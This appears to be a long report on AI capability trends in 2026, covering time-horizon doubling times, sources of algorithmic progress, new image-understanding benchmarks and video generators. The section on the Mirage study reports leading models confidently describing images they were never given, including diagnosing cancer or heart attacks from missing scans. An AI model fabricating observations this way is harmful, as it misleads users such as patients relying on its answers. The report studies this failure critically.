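Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, growth looked faster on the larger task set. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. People had completed and timed only five of the 31 longest tasks, and METR used estimated times for the others.

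In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that rate the horizon grows roughly tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3 times a year if it doubles every seven months. Earlier in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up so much of companies' computing budgets that it could no longer expand as quickly. By November there was little sign of a slowdown.

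The horizon depends a good deal on which tasks METR uses. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she concluded that this was too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. Doubling every 3.6 months from there would have given about 50 hours by October, but the best result on the new tasks was 27 hours, close to her original forecast. The new tasks are harder, which probably explains at least part of the difference.

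### What the time horizon leaves uncertain

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. METR's analysis treats human task times as exact, although they sometimes come from very few people and leave out failed attempts. Allowing for this uncertainty never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The check could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also affect the doubling time.

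Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

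The best models passed through the easy range mostly in 2024, which exaggerates how fast they improved that year but can't explain the whole speed-up. On METR's first set of tasks, the best horizon rose from 39 minutes in December 2024 to 289 minutes in November 2025, doubling about every four months in the range where Fithian found that progress is harder.

A more basic problem, according to *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), is that no scale for AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so whether progress is speeding up can depend on the choice of scale. Horizons of one, two, four and eight hours in successive years would show acceleration when plotted in hours but constant speed on a logarithmic scale. The time each model stays in first place does not depend on the units. It has become much shorter since GPT-4, but this can also happen because more companies are competing.

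METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares an eight-hour horizon to what a new employee or remote contractor could do without knowing the project, so a model with that horizon can't necessarily do a professional's job for a day. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from the chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, horizons on real work would still be growing as fast as METR's. But Naam reports that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026, which suggests, though over only four months, that progress has been slower on ordinary work than on METR's tasks.

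Models also do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

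### Computer use, driving and video

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used existing benchmarks to estimate horizons for other kinds of work. The growth rates varied widely. The horizon for contest mathematics doubled about every three months, which is about 16-fold growth a year. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months, or roughly 1.5-fold growth a year. Horizons in every domain were still growing at least exponentially.

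In March 2025, the horizon for computer use, meaning tasks such as changing a setting or filling in an online form, was the shortest, at about one-fiftieth of that in other domains. If the other horizons were about an hour, the one for computer use was little more than a minute. It was doubling at a similar rate, though. A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind.

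Part of the problem may have been visual. On OSWorld, where models work from pictures of the screen, the benchmark's creators traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But models did just as badly on WebArena, which gave them the page's structure instead of a picture, so poor clicking cannot be the whole explanation. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports that the best systems at the time completed a little over 40% of OSWorld tasks, while people completed about 73%, although the median task took a person less than two minutes. A model could therefore write software that would take a person an hour to write, but still fail at two-minute tasks in an ordinary office program.

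METR also examined Video-MME, a test in which models answer questions about videos, but left it off the main chart. In a preliminary version of the comparison, the horizon for video understanding was roughly similar to that for software. Answering questions about a video is a different skill from generating one, so METR's results don't show whether progress in video generation has sped up.

### Why GPT-5 seemed disappointing

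GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored about 24 points higher on the ECI than GPT-4, more than three times GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. Many users and commentators thought at the time that GPT-5 showed progress was slowing, but OpenAI had already made most of the gain over GPT-4 with o1 and o3. GPT-5 therefore scored only 1.3 points higher than o3-pro, which had come out two months earlier.

Some forecasters were disappointed too. In the thread that tdo started, one commenter called GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at 80% success strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The scenario's steepest projection reached four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. Another commenter noted that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, was about 75%, while the scenario required 85% by the end of that month. The four-hour projection was too fast. Claude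 Opus 4.5's horizon was about five hours, but only at 50% success. If its 80% horizon was shorter by the same factor as GPT-5's, it was about one hour.

GPT-5 missed an extremely fast forecast, but that doesn't mean progress slowed. Its time horizon was 1.47 times o3's on METR's first set of tasks and 1.77 times on the larger set. If horizons doubled every 131 days, GPT-5's would be 1.82 times o3's, since it came out 113 days later. GPT-5 was therefore close to the trend, although the margins of error are wide enough that its true result could be above or below it.

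A common reply to the disappointment is that progress had moved to work that ordinary users do not see. Someone who asks for a birthday speech benefits little from better mathematics and programming, and chatbots had been writing good speeches since 2022. This fits Epoch AI's results well. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the ECI's faster trend also began while people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall.

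The reply also concedes that progress had become narrower. If the gains are largest where answers are easy to check, users who see little change in their own work may be right about that work. But neither they nor programmers, who have seen faster gains, can infer from their own work how fast AI is improving at other tasks.

### Whether progress sped up again in 2026

Public scores show little sign of a second speed-up. The best ECI score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year. No model had beaten that score by mid-June, so the rate measured up to then is about 13 points a year. The time horizon's doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is slightly longer than the 89 days METR had found for the period since 2024, though the two estimates use different tasks.

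The evidence for a second speed-up is stronger at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports on METR's October 2026 analysis of the company's internal data. METR estimated that AI abilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. The estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released, which may be why the public record shows less of a change.

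Anthropic's public ECI scores partly support this. Its best score rose from 146.9 in September 2025 to 161.0 in June 2026, about 20 points a year, but some of that gain was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. Outsiders cannot check the rest of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

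OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence for acceleration. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of text. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. However, the text comes from OpenAI's own code, so the change may reflect progress in programming more than in language in general.

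### Where the gains came from

Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) that algorithmic progress had contributed most to the recent growth in abilities. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines such progress as a reduction in the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, so a method that reaches last year's score with half the computation counts as a twofold gain.

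Kaplan supports the claim by reporting that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Few companies disclose this figure. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25. Models far better than GPT-4 therefore used at most about five times as much computation, so most of the improvement must have come from something else.

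Kaplan's article also argues that pretraining loss is an incomplete measure of progress, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the loss of four OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

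The index rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The same table shows that pretraining still mattered. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher, although it was well behind o3. These figures support Epoch AI's conclusion that the speed-up was linked to reasoning models.

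In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" Claude models, so Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more computation. If they did, extra computation may explain more of the progress in the most capable models than Kaplan's figure suggests. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked the figure.

"Algorithmic" progress can also include better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was about 44-fold, or just under twofold a year. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gives a guess of 4.5-fold a year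 for abilities such as programming, but that figure includes reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han left out. Their largest training runs also used about ten million times less computation than Kaplan's limit.

Small experiments may miss much of the benefit of a new method, because some methods help more as models get larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of the transformer, which replaced an older type of network called the LSTM. The transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM with 10^15 operations of training, and about 28 times as efficient with 10^17. Much of this algorithmic progress would hardly have shown up without the growth in computing power, so dividing the credit between algorithms and computing power is partly arbitrary.

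Companies also need computing power to find better methods, since they test new ideas by training models. For this reason, Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His figures show that one training run can produce a much better model without much more computation, but not that progress would have been as fast if Anthropic had had fewer chips for its experiments.

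## 2026: Stricter tests of image understanding

By 2026 the best models scored above 80% on MMMU-Pro, too close to the maximum to show how well they understood images. Several teams therefore built stricter tests. They found that leading models could answer many questions about diagrams without being shown the diagrams, yet failed visual puzzles made for young children. Some of these gaps narrowed within months, but only partly because the models had become better at interpreting images.

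### Questions without their pictures

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), most of them at Stanford, asked leading models 200 questions about pictures without including the pictures, such as what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing picture with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average, instead of saying that they hadn't received it. When the team added instructions like those benchmark software often uses, most models did this 90% to 100% of the time.

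The team calls such a description a mirage. It also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from a brain scan, chest X-ray, heart trace, tissue slide and skin photo, 200 times each, without supplying any of the images. Diseases clearly outnumbered normal results, and the common ones included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If someone's photo of a harmless mole fails to upload, the model could still diagnose cancer.

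Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. That ratio overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. For example, all 430 questions in one of the radiology tests have yes-or-no answers, so a model that gets 70% right with the scans could keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

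The figures for MMMU-Pro are easier to interpret because random guessing on its four-option questions gets about 25% right. The last column covers only the questions that none of the three models could answer without the image.

| Model | With images | Without images | Added by images | Questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 18.4 points | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 28.1 points | 67.1% |
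| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 36.4 points | 72.8% |

Without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points above guessing, and the images added another 36. Images added half as much to the score of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model probably makes better use of pictures, although it may also have declined to answer more often when the picture was missing. The images could have added more than 36 points, because the 81.0% score with images may come from the harder official version of the test, on which Google reported the same score.

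The last column is the best evidence that models do look at images when they have them. Only 428 of the 1,730 questions passed the filter, but the models answered about 70% of those correctly. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images. The result was much worse on MicroVQA, a test about microscope pictures, where the same filter cut Gemini 3 Pro's score from 68.8% to 23.2%, compared with 20% for guessing among five options. Some of that fall was inevitable, because the filter also removes lucky guesses and keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer.

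MMMU-Pro already excluded questions that text-only models could answer, so scores of 45% to 50% without images are surprising. Newer models have broader knowledge and may have been trained on some of the questions. The wording of the prompt also affects scores. GPT-5.1 did better in 23 of 30 subjects when the prompt didn't mention the missing image than when the team told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Test designers often ask for such guesses to find questions that can be answered without the image, so they may miss many of them.

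The most extreme result came from a chest X-ray test called ReXVQA. Researchers took a small language model, with 3 billion parameters and no ability to process images, and trained it on the test's roughly 573,000 public questions and answers. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It can only have learned patterns in the questions and answers, such as which findings are usually correct. The radiologists had no comparable practice with similar questions. A hospital that chose software by its score on this test would learn very little about how well the software reads X-rays.

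### Puzzles that young children can solve

*BabyVision*, by Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), gives models much less text to guess from. Its 388 questions fall into 22 types based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. The answers depend on details such as where a line goes after it crosses another. Sixteen adults with university degrees scored 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%. GPT-5.2 came second with 34.4%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

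| Type of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow tangled lines to their ends | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Find the way through a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Count the blocks in a stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Find identical figures | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |

The team also gave 20 of the puzzles to groups of children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points lower than the six-year-olds, and most other models scored lower than the three-year-olds. The comparison with a particular age is rough, because all the children came from one school and 20 points is only four puzzles. The gap between the models and the adults is far too large for these limitations to matter.

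Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn a picture into something like a verbal description before reasoning about it. Such a description can capture "a red car on a road" but not the exact curve of a line. In one puzzle, tangled lines lead from a cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro described the routes in words, switched lines at a crossing and matched two of the objects to the wrong bins.

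The AllSpark team's *ResVision* (2026) attributes part of the problem to how models divide up the picture. In the Qwen3.8 models, each image vector covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. In a photo of a shoe with four white stripes, the stripes covered only two squares, and the model counted three stripes. When the photo was enlarged fourfold, the stripes covered eight squares and the model counted four, although enlarging adds no information.

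The team then placed between 6 and 20 small shapes in a row ten squares long. A simple classifier could read the correct number from the image vectors every time. The language model was right at least 93% of the time when there were fewer shapes than squares, 27% when the numbers were equal, and never when there were more shapes. The information had reached the language model, but the model could not use it. This supports the idea that models lose visual detail between the picture and the reasoning. Choosing a better image size is a simple change that can recover some of that detail, but it raised average accuracy over 29 ordinary benchmarks by only 0.7 to 2.7 points, depending on the model.

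### How BabyVision scores rose

Developers soon began publishing their own BabyVision scores, often with a second score for which the model could write and run code while it worked on the puzzles. The table combines figures from Moonshot AI's model pages for Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3 and from the page for Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2026. The news site ProPakistani also printed the Kimi K3 comparison.

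| Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.5% | 40.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.8% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | not given |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| Kimi K3 | not given | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 88.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | not given | 90.5% |

A model that can run code can rely much less on vision. A short program can compare two figures pixel by pixel, or solve a maze by trying every open path from the entrance. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5% with code, so a user who lets it run code can expect a correct answer to most such puzzles. The score does not mean that the model sees almost as well as the adults who scored 94.1%, because they had no such program.

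Moonshot's two older models show how much code can contribute. From Kimi K2.5 to K2.6, the score rose by 3 points without code and by 28 with it. K2.6 was only slightly better at perceiving images but much better at writing programs to inspect them. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists K2.6's score with code, 68.5%, as its BabyVision score and doesn't mention code. A reader who compared that with Gemini 3 Pro's 49.7% would wrongly conclude that K2.6 was better at perceiving images, because K2.6 scored ten points lower than Gemini 3 Pro without code.

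Qwen's result is different. Its score without code rose by 37 points between two models with the same number of parameters, so neither code nor size explains the gain. Training on similar puzzles might. Qwen doesn't describe its training data, but its other scores offer a clue:

| Test, without code | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | 28.9% | 65.7% | 52% |
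| MathVision, mathematics with pictures | 85.1% | 90.0% | 33% |
| CharXiv, scientific charts | 78.4% | 83.7% | 25% |
| RealWorldQA, everyday photos | 84.1% | 85.9% | 11% |
| ERQA, scenes for robots | 62.5% | 65.5% | 8% |

Errors on everyday photos and robot scenes fell by only about a tenth, and they should have fallen further if the model had improved at image understanding in general. This suggests that Qwen trained its model on the kinds of skill that BabyVision tests. Alibaba and Moonshot employees co-wrote the BabyVision paper, so both companies could have known about the test from the start. Training for these skills would be legitimate and could be useful, but the score would then be weaker evidence of how well the model handles visual tasks outside that training.

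Training on a small set of similar puzzles is not enough to produce such a jump. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on 1,400 such puzzles, and its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. It improved on tasks that involve completing patterns and folding shapes, but its average on tasks that involve following lines and paths fell slightly, from 10.8% to 9.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest that this training mainly teaches a model to reason at greater length in words, which helps little with following a line.

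Other training methods may work better. *VisionFoundry* (2026) trained models on artificial images designed to teach particular visual skills. Every model in the study improved on tests of basic perception, but the effect on general test scores varied. Qwen's scores roughly follow this pattern.

### Basic vision beyond BabyVision

Newer tests suggest that models still have serious trouble with simple visual tasks. Kimi K3, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57% to 60% on PerceptionBench, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announcement describes as a test of basic visual skills. They scored 86% to 91% on BabyVision with code. Moonshot lists no separate PerceptionBench scores with code, so access to code may explain some of the difference.

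Scores vary widely by skill in the official leaderboard results that *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) copied in September. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest overall score but got only 26.9% on the part labelled "Hallu", which presumably tests whether a model reports things that are not in the picture. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 50.6% on that part, despite a much lower overall score. A company that needs a model to say when something is missing would choose badly if it looked only at the overall ranking.

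In November, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance published *HumanSightBench*, a set of 2,876 questions that ordinary people find easy, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. They kept a question only if three people had independently answered it correctly. They also removed questions that models could answer from the text alone, which addresses the problem that Asadi and colleagues found. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the eight models, with 65.6%, but no model scored above 27.5% on counting.

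Those figures are pass@3, so accuracy on a single attempt would be lower. But Su and colleagues also removed questions that models already found easy, deliberately leaving ones that people can answer and models often can't. GPT-6 Astra's score of 65.6% is therefore not a measure of its accuracy on simple visual questions in general. The test is better at showing which skills are still weak, and counting is clearly one of them.

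### Whether models use all the images

Some tasks, such as comparing two scans taken months apart, require several images. In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked whether 32,688 multi-image questions from 19 public benchmarks needed more than one image. They found that 24.2% did not. A single image was enough for 21.2%, and the question alone for another 3.0%.

To find out how much models relied on one image, the team replaced the others with plain grey rectangles. It then calculated what share of the benefit from all the images was left:

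share = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with none)/(accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

Suppose a model scores 40% with every image hidden, 55% with one visible and 60% with all of them. One image provides 15 of the 20 points gained, a share of 75%, so the others add little. Because the formula subtracts the score without images, lucky guesses do not inflate the share as they inflate the 70% to 80% in *Mirage*. Across 23 open models, the median share was 78% on the questions the team rejected and 18% on those it kept. On the kept questions, models did much better with all the images than with one, so they were combining information at least some of the time.

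The models' mistakes show that they often failed to combine information from the images. For three models, the team compared the wrong answers with the answers each model gave when it could see only one image. Between 75% and 85% of the wrong answers matched one of these single-image answers. A wrong option picked at random would have matched 46% to 53% of the time. For example, a model asked whether a tumour has grown might give the answer that the first scan alone suggests.

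The team tested the leading commercial models only on the 400 questions that were hardest for open models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 64.1% and GPT-6 Astra 62.8%. There is no human score for these questions, but reviewers correctly answered 94% of a related set, which the team had rewritten to require several images.

Cho and colleagues also found a reason why ordinary training might not fix the problem. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct final answer, even if the model looked at only one image and got lucky. Training three open models this way on 49,000 multi-image questions changed their scores by −0.9 to +1.0 points. The researchers then gave more weight to the words in an answer that became more probable when the model could see all the images instead of only the most helpful one. Training on the same questions with this change raised scores by 2.6 to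 6.0 points.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the setup

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn unfamiliar games that are simple, abstract and come without instructions. A player has to try the controls, watch what changes on the screen and work out what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1%.

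By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, below the 79% that Mowshowitz gives for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Comparing the 100% with the 79% would therefore wrongly suggest that Astra did better than Fable on the standard setup.

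The setup is the software between the model and the game. It can determine how the model receives the screen, how much earlier play the model can review, and which tools it has. In a long game, a model that loses its record of what a button did must find out again. *VISTA* (2026) describes a setup in which the model chooses which parts of an image to inspect and which individual pixels to read. The paper applies this setup to browser games and to BabyVision's mazes and tangled lines.

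The standard score is fairer for comparing models, while the adapted score is closer to what a company could achieve by building software around one. Both are far above 1%, so the setup can't explain most of the progress since March. But the games also require memory, planning and experimenting, so the scores don't measure how much of the progress came from better image understanding.

### What quickly closed gaps show

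At the start of 2026, BabyVision and ARC-AGI-3 were both examples of what AI could not do, but by the end of the year neither was still a good example. This could mean that models are improving so broadly that any visual weakness will disappear within months, or that a weakness disappears only after somebody publishes a test for it and companies start training for that test. In either case, scores on well-known tests should rise quickly. But weaknesses in skills that nobody measures, such as tracing one cable through a photo of a crowded server cabinet, would disappear within months only in the first case.

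Anthropic's models offer some support for the second view. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2% on BabyVision, and Qwen measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 12.6% without code. Over the same period, the time horizon of Anthropic's best model more than doubled, from about five hours to about twelve. So a large gain in programming brought no visible gain in tracing lines or matching shapes. Different teams measured the two BabyVision scores, and one of them, Qwen, is a competitor, but only a very large error could hide a comparable improvement. The narrow gains at Qwen and the small effect of ordinary training in Cho and colleagues' experiment also fit the second view.

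HumanSightBench provides evidence for broad improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 10.7% of its counting questions correctly, and GPT-6 Astra answered 27.5%. On recognising objects, actions and colours, the scores were 38.3% and 66.7%. OpenAI could not have trained either model for this test, because ByteDance published it later, but OpenAI could have trained them for older tests of similar skills. The filtering may also exaggerate the gain. If Su and colleagues removed the questions that models like GPT-5.6 Sol could answer, that alone would make its score low. They do not say in their description of the filter which models they used.

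A fairer test would start with a dozen simple visual skills that no benchmark covers yet. Researchers would choose questions for each skill without checking which ones models get wrong, then publish the questions for six skills and keep the rest secret. For a year, they would test each new model with the same setup and without letting it run code. If scores rose about as fast on the secret skills as on the published ones, models would be getting better at seeing in general. Gains on only the published skills would come from training for the test. Developers would have to agree not to store the secret questions, since testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers.

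## 2026: Video generators improve but still break physical rules

By November 2026, a 15-second video with dialogue and sound effects cost about a dollar. Some generators could cut between camera shots and keep the same characters in each. But when researchers checked clips for physical errors, or tested generators on tasks such as driving a toy car through a maze, most clips still contained mistakes.

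### Longer clips with sound and several shots

Veo 3 and Sora 2 added sound in 2025. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, released in China in early 2026, could also generate a sequence of shots. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the model generates the shots, cuts and sound in a single pass, which helps keep a character's face the same from one shot to the next. Each clip lasts 4 to 15 seconds. Besides a written description, users can supply up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, such as a photo of a character, a video of a dance and a recording of a song.

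Kuaishou released Kling 3.0 in February, with sound and a 1080p version. Its successor, Kling 4.0, makes single clips of up to 30 seconds in 4K, according to 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*. Google's Gemini Omni Flash accepts text, images and video. The first version made clips of up to 10 seconds, according to *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update with Video API*. On 5 November, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced 15-second clips and a 30% lower price.

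| Model | Released in 2026 | Clip length | Price per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 | February | At least 10 seconds | $0.25 at 720p |
| Seedance 2.0 | Early in the year | Up to 15 seconds | $0.30 at 720p |
| Kling 4.0 | October, after a test release | Up to 30 seconds | Not announced by mid-October |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | November | Up to 15 seconds | $0.07 at 720p |
| MAGI-2 | November | 30 seconds in a demonstration | About $0.07 at 1080p |

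The Kling price comes from Artificial Analysis and the Gemini price from AiSeek's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash extends video generation to 15 seconds* (2026). Google Cloud had charged $0.10 per second for the first Gemini Omni Flash. MAGI-2, from the Chinese start-up Sand.ai, costs 15 yuan, or about $2, for a 30-second clip, according to 量子位's enthusiastic launch article, *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026). Clips of 15 to 30 seconds with sound had become normal by then, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026).

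These are prices per attempt, and many attempts fail. If only one clip in four is usable, each usable clip costs $4.20 at $1.05 per attempt. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a November comparison of four models, says that testing just a few videos cost 100 yuan. It lists common complaints from professional video makers, including faces that change between shots, noodles that twist unnaturally when someone picks them up and shop signs covered in garbled Chinese characters.

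Some companies also released systems that users can steer while the video plays. 王 (2026), in *三条路线、一个赛点，谁能在AI视频的万亿牌局中笑到最后？*, describes PixVerse R1, from January, as the first real-time world model at 1080p. Alibaba's HappyOyster, from April, generates three-dimensional environments for games and films that users can move through. An ordinary generator can work on the beginning and end of a clip together, but an interactive one has to produce footage as fast as the user watches it, because each moment depends on what the user does. Scenes that users can steer can still be inconsistent, so a door that first leads to a kitchen might later lead to a garden.

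### Which models voters prefer

Preference rankings changed within weeks. In June, Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 tied for first place among text-to-video models with sound at Artificial Analysis. Each had 1,211 points, 112 more than the next model, which corresponds to winning about 66% of votes against it. Alibaba's Wan 3.0 entered Arena's video ranking in the top three in the week to 6 September, according to IT之家's weekly summary, *AI大模型周榜* (2026). By the week to 15 November, IT之家 listed it in eighth place, just behind Seedance 2.0 and the newer Seedance 2.5. Newer models can push an older one down the list, so the drop does not necessarily mean that Wan 3.0 became worse.

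The most recent rankings have different leaders:

| Ranking | Date | First place | Also ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text to video | 1 December 2026 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 1,541 | Seedance 2.0, 1,480 |
| Artificial Analysis, image to video | 26 November 2026 | MAGI-2 | Not given |
| SuperCLUE, image to video | 23 October 2026 | MiniMax H3, 71.5 | Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, 67.4; Seedance 2.5, 64.6 |

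SuperCLUE is a Chinese benchmark with its own scoring system, and it lists foreign models only for reference. 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) explains that a model gets zero for any task it can't complete because of content filters, limits on clip length or rules about showing real people. Seedance 2.5 and Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash both lost points this way. If Seedance 2.5 got zero on a tenth of the tasks, it must have averaged about 72 on the rest, roughly the same as MiniMax H3. Refusing to animate a photo of a real person lowers a model's score, but it may be the right choice and is unrelated to how good the model's videos look.

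### Why OpenAI closed Sora

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would discontinue the Sora app and the service that let other software use the model, and it withdrew the product in April. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* cites press reports that daily users had fallen from about a million at launch to under 500,000, while the service cost an estimated $1 million a day to run. That is at least $2 a day, or about $60 a month, per active user for an app that OpenAI had planned to offer for free. According to the reports, OpenAI had moved the computing power to coding and business products. 王 also attributes the closure to trouble making money.

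Sora 2 Pro still appeared in Arena's ranking on 1 December. A model can stay in the ranking after its developer withdraws it, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI has revived Sora.

In 2024 OpenAI called video models a promising path towards general simulators of the physical world. Its decision to close Sora two years later suggests that it expected more from coding, at least as a business. OpenAI also did not seem to need a successful video product to improve its other models, since GPT-5.5 Pro set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index the month Sora closed.

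Other companies made the opposite choice. Google put video generation into its Gemini family. Kuaishou's Kling business raised 19.8 billion yuan in early November from investors including Tencent, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, at a valuation of about $18 billion. DoNews says that valuation was more than Kuaishou's own market value. But much of the demand for AI video comes from short dramas, so investors could expect good returns without believing that video leads to more general AI.

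OpenAI's exit and Kling's funding don't show whether video is central to AI development. A company can close an app and continue the research behind it, and a profitable video generator may contribute nothing to AI's other abilities. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with video and one without, and compare them on tasks that don't involve video, such as planning a delivery route.

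### How often people find physical errors

*Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, March 2026) reported how often generated clips contain physical errors. The study started with 2,486 real videos, each showing a clear physical process, such as someone pouring water. About 70% were filmed from a third-person view, and the rest showed kitchen work from the cook's own viewpoint. Five generators then made their own versions from the first frame of each video and a caption.

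Two reviewers with science or engineering degrees checked each clip independently, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. They found at least one physical error in 83.3% of third-person clips and 93.5% of first-person clips. In one clip, a piece of ice sprayed water for no reason and then grew as it melted.

| Model | Third-person clips with an error | First-person clips with an error |
|---|---|---|
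| Kling 2.5 | 73.8% | 96.4% |
| Sora 2 | 79.2% | 96.6% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3% | 83.5% |
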